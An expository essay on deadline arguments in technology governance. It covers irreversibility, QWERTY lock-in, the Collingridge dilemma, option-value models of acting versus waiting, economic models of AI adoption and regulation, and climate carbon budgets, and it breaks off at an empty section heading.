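# Irreversible deadlines in technology governance and the case for acting now

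## What a deadline argument claims

A deadline argument is the claim that people must start a measure now because it will be impossible or useless after some date. Scientists and governments have argued this way about greenhouse gases, the atomic bomb and the two-digit years in old computer programs. Such arguments are now common in debates over artificial intelligence.

One AI example concerns the theft of models. A trained AI model is a very large file of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, published draft rules for guarding these files against the most capable states. The group is named after Security Level 5, the top of a scale that the research organisation RAND drew up in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5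 Standard for AI Security* that keeping this level within reach for 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now", because secure buildings and new security features in chips take years to develop.

There are five premises in that sentence, and every deadline argument needs all of them:

1. An option disappears after some date. Here it is the chance to have the buildings and chips ready before the models most worth stealing exist.
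2. Losing the option is serious. If no state cares to steal the models of 2029, the date can pass without much harm.
3. A measure available now would keep the option open. Without one, the argument is only bad news.
4. The measure takes time. The time between the decision and the moment the measure works is its lead time, and the deadline minus the lead time is the latest start date.
5. What people could learn by waiting is worth less than what waiting risks.

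Whether a future deadline requires action now depends on the lead time. Suppose, for illustration, that a company wants the protection in place at the end of 2028 and the slowest part takes three years to build. The company needed to start by the end of 2025, so it is already late. If the lead time were one year, the company could spend most of 2027 watching how things develop.

The premise about learning matters because later information may show that the measure was pointless. It is easy to leave out, since "wait and see" sounds like an evasion once somebody has named a date. Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping a choice open until more information comes in. It can favour delay, which keeps open the choice not to spend the money, or an early start, which keeps open the choice to be protected. The Task Force wants an early start for the latter reason. It aims for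 AI companies to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of choosing to, which is a much smaller demand than asking them to switch it on.

### Harm, cost and irreversibility

A deadline argument depends heavily on the loss being irreversible, because nobody needs to hurry if a lost option comes back next year. But "irreversible" is ambiguous. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) begins by observing that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Somebody who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, nobody can have that oil when they otherwise would have. The oil example is awkward for deadline arguments because it means that precaution also causes losses nobody can recover.

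A usable definition of irreversibility has to allow for degrees. A change is irreversible to the extent that undoing it is harder than preventing it would have been, and at the far end of the scale, as with the extinction of a species, nobody can undo it. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is somewhere near the middle. New lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where engineers preferred another, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*. A railway that later wants to convert must pay for the work and also get its neighbours to convert. The loss of Greenland's ice is much harder to reverse. The ice would take far longer to regrow than it takes to melt, and would need a climate colder than the pre-industrial one, according to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023).

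Stolen model weights probably belong there too. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) mentions losses that have some remedy, though outsiders may never be able to know whether it is enough. A company is in that position if the thief who took its weights swears to have deleted every copy.

Irreversibility is different from harm or expense. A flood that carries away a bridge does serious harm, but engineers can build another. A power station may cost billions, yet its owner can close it. The extinction of an obscure beetle may cost nobody any money, but it is permanent. Sunstein thinks that environmentalists who stress irreversibility mean either that it is worth paying to stay flexible while knowledge improves, or that the thing at risk differs in kind from anything that might replace it. In his view, only the first idea gives a reason to spend extra on precaution; the second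 is about how to think of the loss and leaves open what to do. Because the term has so many meanings, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, ask researchers to state their definition explicitly, which people who write about technology should do too.

### Lock-in and the QWERTY dispute

A technology usually becomes irreversible because so many people have adjusted to it that giving it up is too hard, and only rarely because of physics. Lock-in means a state of affairs that keeps itself in place like this, so that leaving it becomes very hard or impossible. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, defines it more widely as any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, including the Great Wall of China. The organisation worries mainly about harmful lock-in, including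 the kind that AI might help to make permanent. Under either definition, lock-in can be good, bad or neutral.

Economists explain much lock-in by path dependence, in which remote events, some of them pure chance, can decide where a process ends up. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example. In the 1860s Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, and he spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were appearing. One, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that suffice for over 70 per cent of English words. Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and it used Remington's layout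 from the start. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better mechanisms were removing the original reason for it.

David gives three causes. First, a typist's training had to match the machine's keyboard layout. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more worth learning. Third, retraining a typist was expensive but changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David calls this third cause the "quasi-irreversibility of investment".

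The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already worked out the general mechanism. Two technologies, A and B, compete. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Say that B's admirers rate it 10 points above A, that A's admirers feel the same way about A, and that every earlier adopter adds 1 point to a technology's worth. While the numbers are close, everyone buys their favourite, and the lead wanders up and down like winnings at coin-tossing. But once A leads by more than 10, even B's admirers do better with A. From then on everybody buys A. In symbols, a B-admirer switches when

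n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of past adopters, b − a is the natural preference for B, and s is the value that each adopter adds. The lead crosses one barrier or the other sooner or later, and nobody can say beforehand which.

In the same example, A's lead becomes harder to reverse as it grows. Winning back the next B-admirer takes a subsidy of a little over 1 point when A leads by 11, and more than 40 points when A leads by 50. The published version of the work, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes that the winner need not be the efficient choice and that standard taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

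"Need not be efficient" is a weaker claim than "was inefficient". David made the stronger claim when he wrote that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", and Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed it. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

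A magazine version of the critique, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), goes through that experiment. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen retrained on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the investigators compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The Navy's report also doesn't explain how the QWERTY typists were chosen. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top time-and-motion expert, and by one later account he ran the experiment.

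There is little better evidence. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both layouts and found Dvorak 4.0 per cent better. If that carried over to ordinary typing, it would be a real advantage, but hardly enough to make an office retrain its staff. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, dispute the "accident" part of the story. According to a count they cite, typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* on an early Remington would raise neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. So QWERTY was a good solution to jamming. This doesn't refute David's other point, that the layout outlived the problem.

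The most useful result of the quarrel is the distinction Liebowitz and Margolis draw, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, between three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left for life. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people knew, or could have known, that a better path was open and failed to take it. Only the third involves an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare in markets, because anyone who can see the better technology can usually profit by promoting it. Their argument is weaker where no owner stands to gain, as with many public rules. The distinction matters for deadlines because someone who says "choose now or be stuck" must show both that the choice will last and that people know enough today to choose well.

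### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can steer it easily but don't understand its effects well enough to know where to steer. By the time they do, the technology is part of the economy and hard to change. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. Part of the later difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in the technology have by then grown up around it and obstruct control.

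Advocates of early action often cite the Collingridge dilemma, which supports their premise that options disappear. But the dilemma also gives reason to doubt that today's measure is the right one, which strengthens the case for waiting to learn more. Collingridge called late change "expensive, difficult and time-consuming", not impossible. He describes change as getting harder over time and doesn't identify a date after which it can no longer be made.

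Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He seldom recommended controlling a technology early. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about staying able to correct mistakes. On this view, the strongest candidates for early action are measures that leave more options later, since they can be worth having even if the forecast behind them is wrong.

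### Dates, thresholds and points of no return

A deadline can be a calendar date or an estimated date. People know a calendar date exactly. For example, programs that stored years as two digits would reach the year 2000 on 1 January 2000, whatever anyone believed. An estimated date is a forecast from evidence. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Such a forecast is called a timeline, and it is best given as a probability distribution, with some chance of an earlier arrival and some of a much later one. Many AI timelines concern transformative AI, which is roughly AI that could change the economy and the balance of power as much as an industrial revolution did. Authors' dates differ partly because they define the term differently.

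A declared date is one that an institution or a campaign chooses. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is an example, and it relies on estimates such as OpenAI's. A company that meets the target will still be too late if automated researchers arrive in 2027, and will have paid for its buildings years early if they arrive in 2035. Nothing has to happen on the declared date itself, so the estimate behind it is what needs examining.

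People also use "deadline" to mean a point of no return or a threshold. A point of no return is the last moment at which someone can still prevent an outcome, and it often comes well before the outcome itself. A loaded tanker a mile from the rocks may already be unable to stop. The point exists whether or not the captain knows where it is, and it depends on the means available. If the tanker could stop faster, the point would be closer to the rocks. A threshold is a level of some quantity, such as the global temperature beyond which an ice sheet keeps shrinking. Converting a threshold into a date requires a forecast of how fast the quantity will rise, and an error in either the threshold or the forecast changes the date.

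Another possibility is gradual worsening, where each month of delay makes things somewhat worse but no month is special. The typewriter keyboard is an example. Each class of newly trained typists made changing the layout a little more expensive. David can say with hindsight that the layout was locked in by the mid-1890s, but nobody at the time could have identified the day it happened. In such cases there may be excellent reasons to act soon, but any particular deadline is one that somebody has declared.

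## Whether to act or wait when a loss cannot be undone

A deadline argument assumes that what people could learn by waiting is worth less than what waiting risks. Economists have had a method for comparing the two since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a planner should give up a natural area for good. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked the same about a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. All three concluded that a planner who replaces every uncertain value with its average before comparing the options will make the irreversible choice too often.

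### The valley and the dam

Suppose a government could flood a wild valley to build a dam. The dam would be worth 100. The valley, if left alone, is worth either 40 or 140 with equal chance, and a survey will show which within a year. The valley's average value is 90, so comparing averages favours the dam.

The government can also wait for the survey. In this example, waiting would lose 5 in electricity that the dam would have produced. If the survey shows that the valley is worth 40, the government builds and gets 100. If it shows that the valley is worth 140, the government leaves it alone and gets 140. The average is 120, or 115 after subtracting the lost electricity. Waiting is therefore better than building now by 15, even though building now is better than preserving the valley forever.

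The government in the example gains by waiting even though it cares only about averages and doesn't fear risk. It gains because it can still build later, but can't get the valley back once it has built. If it could drain the reservoir and restore the valley for free, it should build at once and restore the valley later if the survey turned out well.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the general result from one inequality. Write A for the worth of the dam, V for the worth of the valley, and E for an average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

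E[max(A, V)] ≥ max(E[A], E[V])

The left side is the expected value of choosing after the news arrives (120 here), and the right side is the expected value of having to choose on the averages alone (100 here). The difference, 20, is the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning more, provided that the valley is still there when the news arrives. It can't be negative, because nobody has to act on the news.

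The "quasi" distinguishes quasi-option value from an older "option value" that does depend on fear of risk. The theory of business investment has a closely related concept, the value of being able to postpone a project. Fisher treated this as equivalent to quasi-option value, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if one preserves, while the investment version is the net value of preserving when one expects to learn. For the valley, quasi-option value is 20 and the investment version is 15.

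Waiting can be worthwhile even if the valley is unlikely to be valuable. If p is the chance that the valley is worth 140, waiting gains 40p and costs 5, so it is better than building now when p is above 12.5 per cent. At that point the valley is worth only 52.5 on average, about half as much as the dam. The threshold is the same whether the valley's lower possible value is 40 or zero, because the government would build the dam in either case. People who argue for waiting therefore have to show that the survey could change the decision, even if they can't show that the valley is probably precious.

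The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, states that delaying a decision gains nothing if the ignorance will still be there afterwards. The argument for waiting therefore fails if no survey is coming to reduce that ignorance.

There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice, and the findings differ. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might one day use it to produce a cheaper crop, if nobody ploughs up its habitat first. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value came to $0.328 billion, which would change the decision only if the two options were close in value. The OECD reports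 a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. The effect was larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the implied cost of committing now, instead of a year later with better information, was over three-quarters of what respondents would pay.

The choice about the valley is also all-or-nothing. Later theorists found that when people can choose how much to commit, the prospect of learning sometimes leads them to commit more now. For example, a firm may buy extra machines before it knows next year's prices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that some of these exceptions disappear under a better definition of flexibility, and that the real ones are probably unimportant in practice.

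### The money is gone too

In a deadline argument, the irreversible step is failing to act, whereas with the valley it is acting. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) studied this reversed problem using polluted lakes. Sewage feeds algae, and the trout decline. If the authorities stop the sewage early enough, the trout may recover after some years, but if they stop it later, another fish may have taken the trout's place, and the trout never return however clean the water gets.

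They call a period "critical" if an authority that fails to control pollution then would never find it worthwhile to do so afterwards, whatever it learned. Whether a period is critical depends on economics as well as biology. The trout might die out without making the period critical, if the authority has enough other reasons to want a clean lake. In a critical period, the prospect of better information strengthens the case for acting, because an authority that doesn't act then can't use the information later. One period earlier, while there is still another chance to act, the prospect of learning may strengthen the case or weaken it. Irreversible harm and the prospect of learning more therefore make a clear-cut argument for acting only when the last chance has come.

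Even then, the argument relies on an authority being able to reverse its decision after it acts. Fisher and Hanemann write that polluting can always resume if pollution control turns out to be unnecessary. That's true, but the money spent on the treatment plant can't be recovered. Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is sunk in this way, and that most of it can be delayed until more is known. So a safeguard involves two irreversibilities, the permanent harm it would prevent and the permanent expense of building it. The argument for delaying a dam to protect a valley therefore also supports delaying a safeguard to protect public money.

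Economists who put both irreversibilities into models of climate policy got conflicting answers, which Saphores and Carr summarise in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Pindyck found that greater uncertainty about the future social cost of pollution was a reason to delay. Kolstad, and Ulph and Ulph, found that the answer depended on technical assumptions about people's preferences and about how learning proceeds.

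In Saphores and Carr's model, a planner can make a single fixed payment to cut emissions of a pollutant that builds up and slowly decays. The amount in the environment also fluctuates at random. They ask how high the pollutant level should get before the planner pays. Small fluctuations can raise or lower that threshold, depending on the costs, the interest rate and the speed of decay. When the fluctuations are large enough, the planner should pay at once.

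Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for early action in the model because damage rises faster than the amount of pollutant. If damage is the square of the amount, a steady amount of 10 does damage of 100, but an amount that is 5 half the time and 15 the other half does damage of 125 on average. Wider swings raise the average damage without limit, while the cost of the safeguard stays the same. This is a real argument for acting early, but it applies only to hazards whose damage accelerates in this way.

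### A rule for deadlines

None of these models includes a lead time or an unknown date, which are central to most deadline arguments. But the same method gives a simple rule for them.

Suppose an organisation is considering a safeguard that costs C and prevents a loss of D if it is working before some date. The hazard that would cause the loss is real with probability h. At time s, the organisation will learn whether the hazard is real and when the date falls. The safeguard takes L to put in place, so it will be working at time L if the organisation starts now, and at time s + L if it waits to learn more. If the hazard is real, the date falls before L with probability r, in which case even starting now is too late, and before s + L with probability q.

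An organisation that starts now pays C for certain. It also suffers the loss if the hazard is real and the date comes before L:

expected cost of acting now = C + hrD

An organisation that waits pays nothing if the hazard turns out not to be real. If it is real and there is still time, it pays C. If it is real and there is no longer time, it keeps its money and suffers the loss:

expected cost of waiting = h(1 − q)C + hqD

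Acting now is cheaper when

C < h[(1 − q)C + (q − r)D]

Suppose the safeguard costs 20, the loss would be 200, and starting today would certainly be in time, so r is zero. If the chance that the hazard is real is 20 per cent, the organisation should act now only if q is above 44 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, the threshold for q falls to 11 per cent.

The 44 per cent hurdle comes entirely from the value of waiting for news, which has a four in five chance of showing that the safeguard is unnecessary. If no news were coming, the organisation should buy the safeguard today, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 40, twice the safeguard's price.

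### Why a nearer date can weaken the case

The rule multiplies the loss D by q − r, the chance that the date falls between L and s + L, because waiting until time s causes the loss only if the date falls in that interval. If the date is earlier, starting today is already too late, and if it is later, starting at time s is early enough.

Oddly, this means that a closer date can weaken the case for starting work on a particular safeguard. With the 50 per cent hazard and an even chance that waiting will miss the date, acting now has an expected cost of 20 if r is zero, while waiting has an expected cost of 55, so the organisation should start. Now suppose that experts revise their forecasts and bring the date closer, so that r is 40 per cent while q is still 50 per cent. The expected cost of waiting is still 55, but the expected cost of acting now rises to 60, because the safeguard will often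 be too late even if work begins today. The organisation should then look for a faster safeguard.

When everyone knows the date exactly, the organisation should wait if the news will arrive before the latest start date, because waiting loses nothing. If the latest start date comes first, the organisation should act whenever C is less than hD, which in the example means whenever the hazard has more than a 10 per cent chance of being real. If the latest start date has already passed, the money is better spent elsewhere.

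When the date is uncertain, the choice between acting and waiting depends heavily on how soon we will learn whether the hazard is real. Suppose the date is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 20 years, the lead time is three years, and the hazard has a 50 per cent chance of being real. Each year of waiting then makes action too late for another 5 per cent of the possible dates. With C at 20 and D at 200, waiting is better if the answer will arrive within about two and a half years, and acting is better if it will take longer. An argument for waiting until we know more should therefore say when we will know more. Research programmes also run late, and a two-year slip can make waiting the worse choice.

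### What breaks the rule

The most doubtful assumption is that the safeguard works completely. If it prevents only half the loss, the organisation should use D/2 in the rule instead of D. That weakens the case for acting now considerably, because the safeguard still costs the full 20.

There is a different complication if the deadline is softer than people say, so that a late start still prevents half of the loss. The organisation would then buy the safeguard whenever the hazard proved real, on time or not. Waiting would save the 20 only on a false alarm, and would lose only 100 if the date came first. With r at zero, the chance of missing the date would have to exceed these levels before acting now was the cheaper choice:

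| | Hazard 20% likely to be real | Hazard 50% likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard prevents the whole loss | 44% | 11% |
| Safeguard prevents half of the loss | never | 25% |
| Late start still prevents half of the loss | 80% | 20% |

With the half-effective safeguard, acting now is never better than waiting. Even if waiting were certain to miss the date, acting now would only break even. So someone who argues from a deadline has to defend the measure's effectiveness as carefully as the date, but in practice the date gets most of the attention.

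Other assumptions can fail in either direction:

- The rule treats the safeguard as costing the same later as now. It may get cheaper as technology improves, which favours waiting. Or a rushed start may cost more. If the price would double to 40, then with the 50 per cent hazard any chance at all of missing the date is enough to justify acting now.
- The news at time s settles everything. Real evidence is usually ambiguous, and an organisation that is still unsure at time s has gained less from waiting than the rule supposes.
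- The news arrives whatever the organisation does. Fisher and Hanemann note that this can fail both ways. If people learn about a hazard mainly by leaving it uncontrolled, the case for control is weaker, and if they learn mainly by trying the control, it is stronger.
- Somebody has to supply h, q and r. The OECD remarks that for climate catastrophes there is very little idea of the probabilities. It is still possible to work backwards, and to ask whether the chance of missing the date is more like 5 per cent or 50.

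The rule also leaves out a third option that is often better than acting or waiting, which is to pay for part of the safeguard now. Suppose that design work accounts for 4 of the 20 and takes until time s. The organisation can spend the 4 now, stop if the hazard turns out not to be real, and otherwise finish at time L, as if it had committed from the start. With a 20 per cent chance that the hazard is real, and r at zero, the expected cost is 7.2, compared with 20 for committing to everything now. Doing nothing until time s also has an expected cost of 20 if the chance of missing the date is 44 per cent. The SL5 Task Force proposes something similar in its aim that AI companies should be able to switch on strong protection within six months, though the preparations it has in mind are a much larger share of the total.

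### Three models of AI adoption

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Part of its case was that people should understand the effects of such systems before building them. Economists then began to model whether people would learn anything from a delay. In their models, adopting the technology is the irreversible step, as building the dam was, and going slowly is the precaution.

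Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back and suffer damage from then on. Nobody knows at the start whether it is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is in store, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it were, then μ falls at the rate

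λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch when its gain today exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch early, and the others follow as confidence grows. The best path starts slowly and speeds up later.

As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it appears, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector can't switch back to the old technology. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but at 3.8 per cent it should take almost 60.

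Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why people should adopt a better technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with the enormous benefits still to come. Both reasons depend on their assumption that damage grows in proportion to capability.

The long timescales also come largely from the assumptions. If a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, a year without one is very little evidence of safety. After 20 such years, the probability of disaster has fallen only from 20 per cent to about 8. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the right values are hugely uncertain. They also acknowledge a more basic simplification in their model, where society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology.

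Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his model, people discover harms only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice. Suppose there are two periods and no discounting of the future. Full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 30.

If people can reverse adoption, they should adopt AI boldly. If the chance of harm is 40 per cent, full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people abandon it, and if it isn't, which is 60 per cent likely, they gain another 10. That adds 6 on average, for a total gain of 4, compared with zero from a pause, which wouldn't reveal whether AI is harmful.

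In this numerical version of the Collingridge dilemma, the best choice when adoption can't be reversed is a limited trial. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, someone who expected to learn nothing from using AI would adopt it fully at once. Someone who expected to learn from using it would start at a little under 60 per cent of full adoption and expand if no harm appeared. With a 35 per cent chance of harm, someone who expected to learn nothing wouldn't adopt AI at all, while someone who expected to learn would start at a little under half of full adoption to find out whether it was harmful. The prospect of learning therefore lowers initial adoption when the risk is 30 per cent and raises it when the risk is 35 per cent.

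Gans calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" because it doesn't require using the technology in the real world. Lab learning gives optimists a reason to delay when adoption is irreversible, but it doesn't change what pessimists should do. If adoption is reversible, it doesn't change what anyone should do at the start.

Which model is right probably depends on the harm. Gans suggests that laboratory tests work where the thing tested behaves the same way after release, as with many drugs and building materials. They work less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A test before release may show whether an AI system will write an essay for a student, but it won't show what happens to a generation of students who all have such a system. By this reasoning, the case for waiting is strongest for a harm that people could detect in a laboratory but couldn't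 undo after release, and weakest for one they would discover only through use but could undo. The difficult case is a harm that they would discover only through use and couldn't undo. A small trial helps there only if it can reveal the harm before the harm spreads.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and as time passes, and that nobody can scale back down. A firm decides how fast to scale up. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less than society does about the harms, or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning or exactly what the firm wants.

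They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it were running the technology itself. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty, which makes its private knowledge useful. If a firm that is keener on the technology than society chooses to go slower than the rules allow, it has probably learned something worrying, and society would want it to slow down too.

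Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive cap would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway, at least when the number of technology levels is finite. This matters for deadlines because a government that promises to act by a certain date may no longer want to when the date comes. An adaptive cap is close to a trigger-based rule, which commits a government to act when a stated event or measurement occurs rather than on a stated date. However, the regulator must be able to measure how far a technology has scaled and enforce the limit, and they leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would monitor it.

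They do comment on the 2023 letter, writing in June 2026 that the call for a pause "seems premature" because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The point about learning is fair and fits Gans's model. The point about harm is weaker, because a bad gamble can still turn out well. A government that dams the valley without waiting for the survey, and then learns that the valley was worth only 40, has saved the 5, but it still chose an option worth 100 over one worth 115.

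## Climate change and the 2030 deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report on global warming of 1.5°C. Newspapers told readers that the world had twelve years left to avoid catastrophe. Within months, students were striking from school, Extinction Rebellion was carrying out civil disobedience, and the British parliament had declared a climate emergency.

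The IPCC did not set a twelve-year deadline. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy et al., 2019) traces how people arrived at the number by converting one quantity into another several times, adding a new assumption each time.

### How a danger became twelve years

In the 1992 climate treaty, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They didn't specify how much interference is dangerous, and science alone can't settle it, because a rise in sea level that would cost the Netherlands a lot of money could submerge an atoll nation. Policymakers still wanted a numerical limit, and after considering greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat and sea level, they chose to base it on global average temperature. From the mid-1990s the usual limit was 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The 2015 Paris Agreement added 1.5°C as a more ambitious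 aim, and after the IPCC's 2018 report, campaigners increasingly treated 1.5°C as the limit of safe warming.

Scientists could then convert the temperature limit into a limit on total carbon dioxide emissions, because peak warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, regardless of when they emitted it. Subtracting past emissions from that limit gives the remaining carbon budget.

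The IPCC's 2018 report used the temperature trend to estimate when human-caused warming would reach 1.5°C. It put warming at about 1.0°C in 2017, rising by about 0.2°C a decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.5°C would take about 25 years, which leads to the early 2040s. Allowing for uncertainty, the IPCC gave a likely range of 2030 to 2052. The 12-year deadline in the headlines came from counting from 2018 to the earliest year in that range.

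So twelve years was the early end of a forecast of when the average temperature would pass a limit that politicians had chosen. People had turned that estimate into a deadline, though nothing in the calculation implies that a catastrophe happens in 2030 or that action is useless afterwards.

The IPCC's report also used 2030 in a second way, which was closer to a real deadline. In its scenarios that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 were about 45 per cent lower than in 2010. The world cannot cut emissions that much in a few months, so on this reading the twelve years to 2030 were the lead time, and the latest start date was about 2018. Anyone who took "we have until 2030" to mean that there was time to think about it drew the opposite conclusion from the one the scenarios implied.

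### The calculation in 2026

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, update the IPCC's figures every year. To get the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, they start from human-caused warming, which averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025. They expect changes in other pollutants to add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. A thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45°C of warming, so the amount that fits is

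(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 billion tonnes

People have already emitted 213 billion tonnes of this since the middle of the ten-year period, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost account for another 7 billion. The published figure for what remained at the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes, slightly less than these rounded numbers give. At 2025's rate of emissions the division is

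130 / 42 ≈ 3.1 years

which means that the budget runs out early in 2029. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, also project that it will be gone by 2029.

This estimate is uncertain because it comes from subtracting large, uncertain numbers from each other. An error of 0.01°C in the estimate of past warming changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of emissions. Depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the entire budget. The Global Carbon Project (2025), an international team that publishes its own yearly accounts, put the budget at 170 billion tonnes for the same starting date, or about four years of emissions. Its 2026 figure, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), is 150 billion tonnes, or about three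 and a half years at 2026 emissions.

The budget has also shrunk by more than emissions alone would explain. In 2021, the IPCC estimated it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. By the start of 2026 it had fallen by 370 billion, and emissions accounted for only about 250 billion of that. The remaining third or so came from new data and models, mostly a revised estimate of how much cooling the world will lose as it cleans up aerosols, the tiny polluting particles that reflect sunlight.

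Forster and colleagues also repeat the simpler extrapolation from temperatures. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade, so it should pass 1.5°C around 2030. The 2018 headlines used the pessimistic end of the range, which is turning out to be about right. Better data raised the estimate of warming in 2017 by about 0.1°C, and warming has been faster since then than the 0.2°C a decade the IPCC assumed. With the revised starting point of 1.1°C and the newer rate, the 2018 calculation would have given about 2032.

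To stay within the budget, the world would have to start cutting emissions before any of these dates. If it started at the beginning of 2026 and cut emissions by the same amount every year until they reached zero, they would average half their present level, and the remaining 130 billion tonnes would last 6.2 years instead of 3.1. Emissions would have to fall by 6.8 billion tonnes each year, or 16 per cent of today's level. If the world waited a year first, only 88 billion tonnes would be left, and the yearly cut would have to be 24 per cent. The largest fall on record, during the pandemic in 2020, was 5.7 per cent of fossil emissions, so no realistic plan can stay within the budget, even though some of it is left.

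### When is it too late to start?

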